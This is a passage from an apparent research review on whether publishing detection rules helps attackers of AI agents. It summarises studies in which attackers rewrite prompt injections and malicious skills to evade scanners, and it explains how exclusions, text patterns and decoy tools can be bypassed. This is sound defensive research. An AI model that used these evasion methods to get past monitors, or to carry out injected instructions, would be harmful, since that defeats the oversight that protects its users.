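The rewriter had no access to the detectors' internals, but it had their scores, which give more information than verdicts. An attacker who saw only verdicts could have reached the same miss rates, because the lowest of the four scores falls below the threshold exactly when at least one of the four versions gets through. This would have taken at most four queries per instruction, or 364 per detector, so anyone hosting either model would have had very little time to notice.

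But rewriting also weakened the attacks. The original instructions worked on the target model 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the versions chosen to get past Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% for those chosen to get past ProtectAI-v2. Attackers who evaded the detectors this way lost some effectiveness, which the miss rate alone would not show.

The last row of the table also overstates how much rewriting helped, because it includes attacks that the detector would have missed anyway. In Biswas's larger set of 210 injections, 23% got past the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model and worked without any rewriting, and 29% got past ProtectAI-v2 and worked. Rewriting every attack may therefore have reduced the number that succeeded. A sensible attacker would rewrite only the attacks the detector caught. Biswas doesn't report how many of those worked after rewriting, but with this rewriter they can't have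 been more than about 15% to 17% of the total. Biswas expects a stronger rewriter, or one allowed more attempts, to do better.

These rates describe attackers who rewrite their attacks. Someone who copies an attack from the internet and sends it unchanged isn't trying to evade detection, whether or not the rules are public. The evasion rate in the break-even formula averages over both kinds of attacker, so it could be much lower than the rates in an experiment where every attacker adapts.

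Testing can also reveal what a detector responds to. Biswas varied an instruction's content and setting separately and compared the scores. Prompt-Guard-2 responded mainly to harmful-sounding content, and neither it nor ProtectAI-v2 rated an instruction as more suspicious when it was inside a document, where an attacker would plant it. Someone could learn this from the text of a readable rule, but Biswas learned it by running the detectors, which suggests that withholding the text protects a downloadable detector only slightly.

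### Open and commercial skill scanners

A skill scanner has to judge a whole package, so attackers can vary an attack in more ways than they can with a single paragraph. In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) had three language models insert 13 kinds of attack into 17 of Anthropic's official skills, producing 187 malicious skills. The models had up to five attempts at each one, and between attempts they received feedback from any scanner that had detected the change.

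To imitate an attacker who reads the rules, Kim and colleagues also gave the models the patterns used by skill-security-scan, an open rule-based scanner. For Snyk Agent Scan, a commercial product, the models had only feedback. They had no information about SkillScan, another commercial scanner, which the researchers used only at the end. The ranges below cover the skills made by each of the three models.

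| Scanner | What the attacker had | What counted as detection | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-security-scan (open) | Rule patterns and feedback | Any new warning | 2.1–7.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan (commercial) | Feedback | A new high-severity warning | 9.2–16.7% |
| SkillScan (commercial) | Nothing | The scanner's own verdict | 0–1.3% |

The open scanner caught fewer attacks than Snyk's, but this doesn't clearly show that publishing its rules did harm. The gap was largest against the weakest attacking model, where the open scanner caught one skill out of 48 and Snyk's caught eight. Against the strongest model, the open scanner caught six out of 76 and Snyk's caught seven. The products also contain different rules, and the researchers counted even minor warnings as detections for the open scanner but not for Snyk's.

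SkillScan's results make secrecy look even less useful. The scanner caught at most one skill in any of the three sets, although the attacking models had seen neither its rules nor its verdicts. If a scanner would miss an attack anyway, reading its rules doesn't help that attack evade it. The low recall of Cisco's and NVIDIA's skill scanners in the earlier tests also suggests that secrecy is of little use.

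Repeated refinement did not steadily lower the rule-based scanners' detection rates, which mostly stayed below 20% and rose and fell between attempts. The instructions for each revision included the open scanner's patterns, so if reading them had helped a great deal, one might expect a clear drop after the first attempt.

This is limited evidence because the rates were already low, and in sets this small a single skill changes them by one or two percentage points. Some of the attacking models also refused to continue. GPT-5.4-mini refused to produce a new version in 42.9% of final attempts, so the researchers used the last version it had produced.

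Feedback did help against a language-model scanner that was catching most of the attacks. In the set made by GPT-5.4, the scanner detected 92.1% of skills at the first attempt and 85.5% after one revision, and its detection rate also fell in the other two sets. How much feedback helps may depend on what the scanner analyses, since *Seeing Is Not Screening* (2026) found feedback less useful against a scanner that works out what a skill would do.

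Choosing a suitable attack had a more consistent effect on the rule-based scanners than revising one. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 apply all 13 kinds of attack to every skill, then compared the results with a set in which it chose the kinds that best fitted each skill. The open scanner detected 12.1% of the first set and 7.9% of the second, while SkillScan detected 5.4% and 1.3%. The difference was about four percentage points for both scanners, even though the attacker had the rules of only one. An attacker can choose a suitableattack without knowing anything about the scanner.

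Kim and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would carry out the attacks after loading these skills. If evasion weakened the attacks as much as it weakened Biswas's injections, some of the skills that escaped detection would have done no damage.

### Learning about a hosted detector

Biswas could run the detectors privately, but to learn about a hosted detector, an attacker has to send queries to its owner. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used queries to approximate the safety filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85.

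Copying the rules through queries is cheap, but it isn't the same as obtaining them. Yao and colleagues couldn't compare their copy with the real rules, so their figure of more than 90% for "rule matching" comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values. They don't report using the copy to get an attack through. They recommend that vendors watch for suspicious patterns of queries, which could make copying more expensive.

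Attackers can also use a different detector that they can run themselves. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, found that altered prompt injections evaded Azure Prompt Shield about 64% of the time on average when attackers had only its verdicts, and about 70% when they also used an open detector.

The open detector was ProtectAI-v2, which has no readable rules, so the extra six points come from access to a local model. Hackett and colleagues also assumed that attackers could send unlimited queries. Outside help adds little under that assumption, because attackers can keep trying without it. If Microsoft closed accounts after a few failures, both success rates would probably fall, and outside help might add more than six points.

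The same thing could happen with open rules. An attacker who has practiced evading an open rule pack may find it easier to evade closed products that copied from it. Nobody has measured how much this practice helps against agent rules.

### An attacker who knows the rules

In *PRETEXT* (Kaiser and Dhar, 2026), an automated attacker had SkillSpector's full rules and saw which ones fired. It succeeded in 63.2%, 70.5% or 96.7% of runs against the fixed scanner, depending on the language model in use. A run counted as a success only if the skill evaded the scanner, carried out the attack and still did the harmless task its user wanted.

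These high rates don't show how much publishing the rules helped attackers, because Kaiser and Dhar gave the rules to every attacker and had no comparison group without them. Each attacker also received feedback after each failure, could revise up to three times per run, and kept notes from earlier runs. Any of these could account for much of its success.

One result suggests that testing can still help an attacker who has read the rules. When the scanner used the model gpt-oss, the attacker's success rate rose over ten rounds even though it had the full rules from the start, so it evidently learned something from the attempts that it hadn't learned from the text. When the scanner used Qwen3, the attacker found a successful approach almost immediately and had little left to learn.

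The results also varied by more than 33 percentage points under the same rules. Kaiser and Dhar attribute this to differences in the models' safety training. But each test used the same model in the scanner and as the agent that loaded the skill, so the variation could come from how well the model detected attacks or how readily it carried them out. Either way, an attacker who knew the written rules had only part of the information it needed.

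SkillSpector's text patterns and other fixed checks contributed little to its defence. When Kaiser and Dhar rescanned 178 skills from the last round with the language model switched off, the fixed checks flagged 5.6% of them. The attacker had designed these skills to beat the whole scanner, so this doesn't show how well the fixed checks would do against ordinary attacks. But the fixed checks also had 0% recall in the earlier test, on skills nobody had tuned against them. This suggests that keeping the checks secret would not have made them much more useful.

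Kaiser and Dhar also tested a scanner that learned new criteria from its mistakes and kept them hidden from the attacker. The attacker's success rates fell to 77% at most, but they may have fallen because the criteria were new, not because they were hidden. By the last round, the scanner also flagged between 18% and 62% of harmless skills, which few companies would accept even in exchange for better security.

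The study omits closed commercial scanners because their rules aren't public. Kaiser and Dhar expect the attack to work on them too but call this a conjecture. The same obstacle probably affects much evasion research. Researchers attack the scanners whose rules they can read, so they publish more defeats of open scanners, and a buyer could mistake this for evidence that closed ones are stronger.

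### The missing comparison

To measure what reading the rules adds, researchers would have to vary the attacker's knowledge of them and keep everything else the same. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist.

The simplest design would use four groups of similar attackers, all working against the same detector with the same time, money and feedback:

| | Can't run a local copy | Can run a local copy |
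|---|---|---|
| **Can't read the rules** | Verdicts from the hosted detector | A packaged detector with hidden rules |
| **Can read the rules** | Rule text and hosted verdicts | The full open pack |

Comparing the two groups with a local copy would show how much reading the rules helps attackers who can test in private, and comparing the two groups without one would show how much it helps when the vendor can see their failed attempts. If the rule is a regular expression, the group with the text but no local copy would be artificial, because anyone who can read the expression can run it. That group makes more sense when the rule is a plain-language criterion applied by a hosted model.

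Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose reading the rules raised the share of successful attacks from 30% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

independent attacks in each group. PRETEXT had 60 runs per model in its final round. Even with a group that lacked the rules, an experiment of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points.

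Researchers would also have to count as successes only the attacks that both evade the detector and work. Otherwise, attackers who read the rules might seem to do better only because they knew how to make an attack harmless enough to pass. The experiment should also record how many attempts failed before each success. If both groups eventually succeeded equally often but attackers who had read the rules failed far less, publication would still matter for a hosted service that closes accounts after failed attempts.

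A vendor could run this experiment on its own detector before deciding whether to publish its rules. It could hire two teams of testers and show the rules to only one.

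## Which rules still work after attackers have read them

Attackers who have read a rule that matches a phrase can evade it by writing a different phrase. A rule that matches the theft itself may keep working, because reading it doesn't give them another way to steal. Most published rules fall between these extremes.

### Specificity and evasion cost

Narrow text patterns are popular because they raise few false alarms. Hardly anyone writes a stock injection phrase by accident, so a rule that matches the whole phrase seldom fires on ordinary mail. But the attack works with any wording that the model follows, so an attacker can evade the rule by writing a new phrase in a few minutes.

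Each extra condition a rule requires reduces false alarms but makes the rule easier to evade. Suppose two suspicious features each appear independently in 1% of harmless messages. A rule that fires on either feature flags about 2% of harmless messages, while a rule that requires both flags only 0.01%. An attacker has to remove both features to evade the first rule, but can evade the second by removing either one.

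One of Elastic's public rules shows the same trade-off. It flags messages to ChatGPT Enterprise that combine at least two of four common jailbreak techniques. According to detection.fyi, a website that lists public detection rules, requiring two techniques prevents alerts on documents that merely quote one jailbreak phrase. That requirement is sensible for a security team with little time, but anyone who reads the description learns that the rule ignores messages with only one of the four techniques.

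A behaviour rule can be much harder to avoid. Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and a rule blocks payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list. An attacker who has read the rule can word a false invoice however they like, but the money still has to go to an approved account. They could try to take over an approved supplier's account, but that takes far more effort than rewording an invoice. They could also make the company pay a supplier twice, which would do some damage but earn them nothing.

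This protection causes false alarms for the company. Every new supplier triggers the rule until someone approves the account, and an agent with more varied work would trigger such rules more often. Rules that match narrow text patterns rarely cause false alarms, which is probably why so many of them exist.

### Scoring a rule by its weakest part

David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" ranks the clues attackers leave by how hard each one is for them to change. In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, turned this idea into a method for scoring detection rules. It proposed measuring robustness alongside precision and recall. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) defines an accurate rule as one with few false alarms and few misses, and a robust rule as one that stays accurate when attackers change their methods.

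The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) lists the method's five levels. The examples in the last column apply the levels to agents and are not MITRE's.

| Level | What the rule depends on | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The technique itself | Files reaching an unapproved recipient, by any route |
| 4 | Some ways of carrying out the technique | Files leaving through the agent's email tool |
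| 3 | Tools already on the system, or activity inside the network | Use of a particular installed program |
| 2 | Tools the attacker brings, or activity at the network's edge | A distinctive part of an attacker's own software |
| 1 | Values that change easily | A stock injection phrase |

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* scores a rule by the lowest level at which an attacker could evade it and still succeed. A rule that requires both a certain phrase and file theft would therefore score 1, since an attacker could avoid it by changing the phrase. The center's *Overview* gives the example of a rule that matches a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so this rule also scores 1.

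The method also scores the source of the data. Attackers can manipulate an ordinary application's log more easily than a record from the operating system's kernel. Similarly, a record of tool calls from separate monitoring software deserves more trust than an agent's own account of its actions, because an injected instruction can change that account.

Adams and colleagues recommend starting a robust rule with events that occur however the attacker carries out the technique. The rule writer then chooses the ones that seldom occur in harmless activity, and adds exclusions last, using only values that attackers can't easily change. For an agent that might leak files by email, the writer could start with every outgoing attachment, narrow the rule to recipients outside the company, and exclude addresses on a list that only an administrator can edit. Excluding messages with a certain subject line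 would be a mistake, because an attacker could inject an instruction to use it.

These scores are expert judgements about difficulty, so a 5 doesn't mean a measured share of attackers failed. The method covers computer and network logs, and nobody has shown that it predicts evasion of rules for agents. A robust rule can still produce too many false alarms to be useful. Version 3.0 added guidance for techniques that look the same whether or not the person using them is honest, a common problem with agents that have wide permissions.

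Sigma's public collection now has a tag for these scores, according to Adams and colleagues. A company could use it to find which of its rules are easy to evade and back them up with stronger defences. Attackers can read the tag too, though they don't need it to see that a rule matching one phrase or one hash is easy to evade.

### What ATR's test results measure

ATR's published results measure accuracy on fixed collections of attacks. ATR's README gives these figures for version 3.5.0, which the project tested on 16 June 2026:

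| Test set | Attacks or samples | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected from the internet | 650 | 97.2% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 69.6% |
| PINT-format set | 850 | 63.6% |
| garak, all families of attack | 3,475 | 38.3% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0% |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0% |

Garak is NVIDIA's open-source tool for testing language models. The 97.2% figure that ATR publicises covers jailbreaks that were already circulating. The full garak collection also includes several kinds of disguised text that ATR's patterns don't target. The README describes PromptBench and PromptInject as academic sets of paraphrased attacks that text patterns inherently can't match. ATR catches only 2% to 6% of three sets of plainly harmful requests, but those sets test whether a model refuses to help with something dangerous, and prompt-injection rules aren't meant to catch such requests.

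None of these figures measures what happens after attackers read the rules. The people who wrote the jailbreaks behind the 97.2% weren't trying to avoid ATR, so the figure doesn't mean that only 2.8% of informed attackers would get through. The zeros show that a paraphrase can defeat the whole pack even if its author has never seen a rule, so keeping the pack secret would not have helped against those attacks.

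The high score still matters because many attackers copy jailbreaks from the internet without changing them. ATR therefore works best against attackers who haven't read it.

Writing more rules of the same kind seems to improve recall little on these tests. On 3 June Help Net Security reported results from an earlier, smaller version of the pack. Between that version and 3.5.0, recall on HackAPrompt rose from 66.0% to 69.6%, recall on the full garak collection slipped from 38.5% to 38.3%, and the two scores of zero did not change. The new rules may cover attacks that these sets don't contain. But Adam Lin, the maintainer, told Help Net Security that every rule in the evaluations had passed its own tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a rule will catch attacks its author didn't think of.

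The recall figures also seem to come from the default lane, since the README says the false-positive rates in the same table do. The strict lane cuts false alarms from about 9% of harmless items to about 0.24%, but the README says it also catches fewer attacks, without giving a number. A company that uses the strict lane for automatic blocking shouldn't expect 97.2% recall.

If 100 of every 100,000 items are attacks, the default lane would catch about 97 of them at its best published recall, but it would also raise about 9,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real. The strict lane would raise about 240 false alarms on the same items, so even if it caught only half the attacks, about 17% of its alerts would be real. Most security teams would prefer the strict lane because it would produce few enough alerts for them to read.

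The strict lane may be easier to evade, however. It uses only the most mature rules, and a second check based on a numerical representation of the text must confirm each match. An attacker therefore needs to get past only the rule or the second check, not both.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on which harmless examples are tested. The default lane has a false-positive rate of 9% on the 65,000-sample test but only 0.25% on the PINT-format set. A company should measure the rate on its own traffic before choosing a lane.

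### Evading log rules with the text in hand

The best test of public rules against people who had read them comes from ordinary computer security. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied all 292 Sigma rules that existed in February 2021 for detecting programs starting on Windows computers. They read each rule and its references, carried out the activity it was meant to detect, and then looked for a way to do exactly the same thing without triggering it. They counted an evasion only if it triggered no other Sigma rule either.

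| Result | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evaded | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evaded | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly evadable, but not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Faulty, so excluded from the test | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

The researchers could therefore fully or partly evade 44% of the rules by altering commands without changing their effect. Nearly half of the search terms in these rules matched the text of a command, even though the rules seem to be about behaviour. A rule meant to detect what a program does is still a text pattern if it identifies the action by how the command is spelled.

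Everyone in this test had the rules, so the test doesn't show how many evasions depended on reading them. Uetz and colleagues point out that an attacker can also evade a rule by accident, by using a slightly different command. The 44% is also a share of rules, not of attacks, so it can't be used directly as the evasion rate in the break-even formula.

An intruder usually has to take several steps, and every step is a chance for some rule to fire. Suppose an attack has five steps, each under a different rule, and the attacker can evade 44% of rules. If there is only one way to take each step, the chance of evading all five is

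0.44⁵ ≈ 1.6%.

But an attacker who has read the rules can choose the steps to suit them. If there are three ways to take each step, each under its own rule, the chance that at least one of the three is evadable is 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82%, and the chance of getting through all five steps is

0.82⁵ ≈ 38%.

The calculation assumes that the rules' weaknesses are independent, which is unlikely, but it shows why several layers of easily evaded rules protect less than they seem to. An attacker who hadn't read the rules would have to find a way past them by trial and error, and might trigger an alert.

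Uetz and colleagues thought rewriting the patterns wouldn't fix the problem, because no one can list every variation of a command. They built AMIDES, an open-source system that runs alongside the rules. It learns from the text of the rules and from a company's harmless activity, then flags events that look more like a rule than like normal activity. Each alert lists the rules the attacker most likely evaded, and the correct rule was in the top ten for 95% of the evasions AMIDES caught.

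AMIDES was trained on two weeks of records from a network with more than 50,000 users, then tested on the next two weeks of records and 512 handmade evasions. It caught 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alarms on 74 million harmless events. A more sensitive setting would have caught 75%, but only about one alert in ten would have been real. The evasions came from a separate test system. Dhananjeyan and U mistakenly say in their account of the study that they came from the live network.

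The people who made the 512 evasions had the Sigma rules but weren't trying to evade AMIDES, so its 70% detection rate may fall against attackers who are trying to. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make a malicious command look like everyday work. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would have only one attempt before risking an alert, but they didn't test it.

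A detection rule may still be useful after attackers have read it and its exact pattern has stopped working. The rule still describes what an attack looks like, so a company can use it to train a detector, as AMIDES does. Attackers can download both the rules and AMIDES, but without the company's own activity records they can't build an exact copy of its detector to practise on.

### Exclusions that attackers can satisfy

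One careless exclusion can make a robust rule easy to evade. By MITRE's reasoning, a rule that would otherwise score 5 should drop to 1 if an attacker can avoid it by using an excluded filename.

Public rules contain many exclusions of this kind. Dhananjeyan and U found that an attacker with no special privileges could exploit nearly two-thirds of the Sigma exclusions that refer to a file's location or name. Exploiting another 33.0% required permission to write to a protected folder. MITRE advises writing exclusions only on values that are hard for attackers to change, so most of these exclusions don't follow its advice.

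How much an attacker gains also depends on how broad the exclusion is. About half of the 5,336 values that Dhananjeyan and U examined were easy to satisfy but covered only one named file. Another 657 (12.3%) were both easy to satisfy and broad, covering whole folders or families of names, and these are few enough for maintainers to check by hand. A further 18.4% were narrow and required privileges, and Dhananjeyan and U advise leaving those alone.

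Their example of a rule that narrowed over time concerns a Windows component that both backup software and ransomware use. Contributors added 27 exclusions to the rule, and 24 remain. In October 2022 they added broad exclusions for installed programs and asked users, in a comment, to replace these with exclusions for the specific programs they run. The broad exclusions were still there more than three years later, and every company that copies the rule without reading the comment copies them too.

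Dhananjeyan and U think exclusions last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Of the exclusions that contributors removed, about half were removed within six months and almost none after two years.

The study didn't observe attackers or any company's systems, so it can't show how often anyone has used these gaps. Only about one in five Sigma rules has an exclusion.

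Agent rules are starting to include exclusions too. One of Elastic's public rules detects programs that open a developer's secret file and then contact a cloud service that can issue credentials. It excludes the cloud providers' own credential files because legitimate software also reads those files before contacting the service, according to detection.fyi. Without that exclusion, the rule would probably produce constant false alarms, but anyone who reads it learns which files it doesn't cover.

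Maintainers can sometimes repair an exclusion without bringing back the false alarms. In one Sigma revision, a contributor replaced five exclusions based on program names with three based on full file paths. An attacker can easily rename a file but needs privileges to put it in a protected folder.

### Judging skills by what they do

If rules about actions are harder to evade than rules about text, they should hold up better when attackers disguise a malicious skill. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing existing scanners with its own system, which runs each skill and monitors the result.

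SkillSentry works out what a skill needs to do for its advertised purpose. It then runs the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary simulated environment and in one with an added decoy, such as a credential that the task doesn't require. It reports a violation only if the skill caused a completed action outside its purpose. For example, a document formatter may open the document but not search for passwords.

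Li and colleagues used four published or adapted methods of disguising harmful skills without removing the harm. These results are for the disguised skills and for harmless ones in the same tests:

| Scanner | Recall across the four methods | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco skill scanner, default static checks | 0% on all four | 0–9% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, static checks | 0%, 0%, 24% and 100% | 26–80% |
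| Cisco skill scanner with language model | 28–98% | 8–28% |
| SkillSentry | 76–100% | 0–18% |

SkillSpector's detection rate was 100%, but its false-positive rate was 80%, so it was flagging nearly everything. Cisco's default checks had caught 79% of harmful skills in one ordinary benchmark and 45% in another, which suggests that disguise made them much less effective. But they had caught only 2.5% in a third, and the disguised skills weren't versions of the ones in these benchmarks, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure the effect of disguise.

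Li and colleagues' results support judging skills by behaviour when appearances change, but they don't show how SkillSentry would do against someone who knew how it worked. The disguises weren't designed around SkillSentry, and Li and colleagues don't describe the attackers as having read any scanner's rules. An informed attacker might try to make a skill behave well during tests. SkillSentry can return "unresolved" when it fails to trigger a suspected behaviour. This is more useful than a false assurance, but someone then has to decide whether to install the skill.

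### Decoys and approved values

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, wrote attacks that assume the attacker knows about the defence. AgentShield gives an agent three fake tools and five fake credentials that no legitimate task requires. It also checks the values in each tool call, such as payment accounts and email domains, against approved lists. It doesn't read the injected text, so rewording an attack helps the attacker only if it changes what the agent does.

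Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks for three levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level the attacker knew that some defence existed, at the next the names of the fake tools, and at the highest how all the layers worked. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on four models.

| Model | Runs | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
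| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | None to detect |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 5 (29%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 2 (8%) |

Rassul and Rashid report no evasions on the two commercial models, but GPT-5-mini resisted every attack, so that result rests on 43 successful attacks against GPT-4o-mini. Even if those were independent, an evasion rate of up to about 7% would be consistent with seeing none. But the same attacks ran several times, so the successes weren't independent and the true rate is even less certain.

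The paper doesn't break the results down by how much the attackers knew, so readers can't tell whether knowing more helped them. Some of the attacks may also have been poor tests of evasion. The paper's example of a low-knowledge attack directs the agent to one of the fake tools, which is what AgentShield is designed to catch. In a separate test of ordinary attacks on GPT-4o-mini, 12 of the 129 successful attacks escaped detection, a higher rate than for the attacks designed to evade detection.

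The paper's results for ordinary attacks on GPT-5-mini also call for caution. It counts 125 successes in one place but reports in another that the model obeyed none, with or without a different defence. The two counts may use different definitions of success, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

The 48 attacks were also a fixed set that the researchers wrote by hand, so AgentShield hasn't been tested against attackers who adapt to it. A real attacker could revise an attack after each failure, as the automated attacker in PRETEXT did. Rassul and Rashid cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past all 12 defences they tested, with success rates that Rassul and Rashid put at over 90%.

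All seven evasions came from two gaps. In one, AgentShield required an exact match with the approved list, so a difference in formatting defeated the check. In the other, the agent put stolen data in a field that AgentShield didn't check. Both gaps can be fixed, and the attacker didn't have to give up anything to exploit them. As with the Sigma rules, the weak point was checking an action by matching exact text.

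One finding favours publishing defences that use fake tools. Some of the attacks warned the agent that a tool was a trap and should be avoided, yet agents across the four models called fake tools 87 times. In ordinary computer security, an intruder who knows which file is fake can leave it alone. Someone attacking through an AI agent has to get the agent to avoid the decoy, and agents don't follow injected instructions reliably.

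The approved lists probably lose less of their effectiveness than the decoys do when attackers read the rules. Attackers who learn the name of a fake tool can at least try to steer the agent past it. Knowing that payments may go only to approved accounts doesn't get an attacker's account approved, and the company can publish that rule while keeping its list private. Rassul and Rashid say that an attack which uses only approved tools, values and recipients will escape every layer. Having to stay within those limits seriously restricts a thief who wants money in their own account, but hardly restricts someone who only wants to embarrass the company by sending a foolish email to a real customer.

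AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini. But those runs used a benchmark whose legitimate accounts and addresses the researchers could list in advance. A real company keeps gaining customers and suppliers, so its staff would have to keep updating the lists, and they might approve whole domains to save time.

### Two published rules compared

Publication can affect the ATR rule that matches a stock injection phrase differently from an Elastic rule that detects destructive cloud commands. Elastic's rule fires when a coding agent, directly or through a command shell, starts a command that would shut down cloud servers, remove storage or delete user accounts. Detection.fyi links the rule to a malicious release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. That release showed that attackers can use an agent's own credentials against its user.

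An attacker who has read ATR's rule knows enough to reword an attack to avoid it, and the reworded attack can do just as much harm. Publishing the rule still gives away little, because an attacker could have guessed that rewording would work without seeing the rule.

An attacker who reads Elastic's rule still has to destroy the servers, using either a destructive command that the rule doesn't list or a route to the cloud account that it doesn't watch. That is harder than rewording a sentence, but may not be very hard. Uetz and colleagues' results suggest that if the rule recognises commands by their exact text, a small variation might be enough to evade it. The rule would probably score about 3 on MITRE's scale because it depends on tools already on the machine, and lower if its text matching is fragile.

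Suppose, for illustration, that the text pattern catches 30% of attackers who haven't read it and 5% of those who have, while the behaviour rule catches 90% and 70%. Publication then means 25 fewer detections per 100 attacks for the text pattern and 20 fewer for the behaviour rule. But the text pattern keeps only a sixth of its protection, while the behaviour rule keeps more than three-quarters. By the break-even calculation, the text pattern would need six times as many users to make up for publication, and the behaviour rule about 1.3 times as many.

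The behaviour rule will raise more false alarms, because developers sometimes ask agents to delete test servers. A company could exclude commands that contain the word "test", but an attacker might be able to add that word. Excluding the cloud account that holds only test servers would work better, because an attacker can't move the company's live systems there before destroying them.

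## How fast rules are repaired and software is patched

Once attackers find a way around a rule, the damage depends partly on how soon someone fixes the rule. In its best-known repair, in May 2026, ATR released two new rules about two and a quarter hours after test cases arrived. But the flaws those rules cover had already been public for about three months, and the rules caught only half of the test cases.

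### Four separate delays

A single figure for speed can mislead because four delays are involved, each with its own start and end:

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Attackers read the rule or first run into it | They have an attack that evades it and still works |
| Correction | Someone discovers that the rule missed an attack | Maintainers release a corrected rule |
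| Delivery | Maintainers release the corrected rule | The rule is running in a user's systems |
| Patching | The software's maker releases a fix for the flaw | The user installs it |

Rule repair time is the time it takes to correct a detection rule plus the time it takes to deliver the corrected rule to users. It doesn't include the time before anyone notices that the rule missed an attack, which may be longer than either because a missed attack raises no alert.

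If attackers adapt again after every correction, the rule works for this share of the time:

A / (A + D + R),

where *A* is the time attackers take to adapt, *D* is the time until someone discovers the miss, and *R* is the rule repair time. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers adapt in 7 days, someone discovers the miss after 30, maintainers take 10 days to correct the rule, and delivery takes another 3.5. The rule then works about 14% of the time. Cutting the correction to two hours raises that only to 17%. Keeping the slow correction but discovering the miss after 10 days raises it to 23%.

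If reading a rule lets attackers adapt in half the time, defenders must also find and fix its gaps in half the time for the rule to work for the same share of the time as before. Outside readers might help by looking for attacks the rule misses before attackers use them. A vendor that hosts its detector can instead save time on delivery, because updating its own servers corrects the rule for every customer.

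Fast repair does least for narrow text patterns, because *A* is close to zero for them and the corrected rule soon fails again.

### Flaws with and without a patch

Prompt injection usually can't be eliminated with a patch, because nobody knows how to make a language model reliably tell instructions from data. Microsoft (2025) therefore describes its defence as several layers. Some make the model less likely to mistake outside text for instructions, some detect attacks, and others limit the damage, for example by asking for the user's consent or blocking known ways of sending data out. A company can improve each of these layers over time.

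Microsoft's *When prompts become shells* (2026) describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. An injected prompt could run code on the agent's computer through the flaw in the Python version, and could write files outside the agent's isolated code environment through the flaw in the .NET version. In both cases the model worked as designed, but the framework trusted what the model passed to it.

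Users can fix both flaws by upgrading, without rewriting their agents. An attacker may still be able to plant instructions that an upgraded agent follows, but those instructions can no longer reach the dangerous functions. The patch doesn't prevent the other consequences of prompt injection.

The Python flaw also shows that a quick correction isn't always the right one. The framework already had a check that worked much like a text-pattern rule, rejecting code that contained any name on a list of dangerous ones. Microsoft's researchers, who could read the source code, got past it because the list was incomplete, though they didn't give a success rate. Microsoft could have added the missing names in minutes, but someone might then have found others. Its fix instead relies mainly on lists of what the code may do and rejects everything else.

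### ATR's response to the Semantic Kernel flaws

ATR dates the two flaws to 7 May 2026, when Microsoft published its post, but the official vulnerability records are more than two months older. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) dates from 6 February, and its *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) from 19 February. Each record rated its flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and already listed a fixed version. On 10 March, Microsoft added an entry for the Python flaw, *GitHub* (2026), to its own security guide.

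| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the .NET record | Days since the Python record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Record and fix for the .NET flaw | 0 | – |
| 19 February | Record and fix for the Python flaw | 13 | 0 |
| 7 May | Microsoft's technical post | 90 | 77 |
| 11 May | Test cases arrive and ATR releases its rules | 94 | 81 |
| 18 May | Latest date for the next weekly sync | 101 | 88 |

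According to the Agent Threat Rules (ATR) README, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent, an AI system that writes software, proposed a change to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit at 06:07 UTC on 11 May. The change included test cases written on the assumption that ATR would detect attacks on the two flaws. ATR released two rules at 08:24. Both times come from the project itself. The project also says in the README that Copilot's proposal was not an endorsement by Microsoft's security team.

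ATR wrote the new rules after the test cases arrived, and the rules matched two of the four. ATR's website nevertheless says that the coding agent assumed ATR already covered the flaws and that "the assumption was correct". Four cases are too few for a useful estimate of recall, but the two misses show that the repair was incomplete.

Delivering the corrected rules took longer than correcting them. Microsoft's toolkit takes new ATR rules once a week, so it could have received them as late as 18 May, 11 days after the post. Its users then had to update their copies before the rules could protect them.

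Other defenders had rules sooner. Microsoft's post of 7 May included searches that customers could run on their activity logs to find cases where an agent's process had started a command shell or another program that intruders often use. That evening CraftedSignal (2026), a feed of security alerts, published a brief recommending a Sigma rule for the same sort of behaviour.

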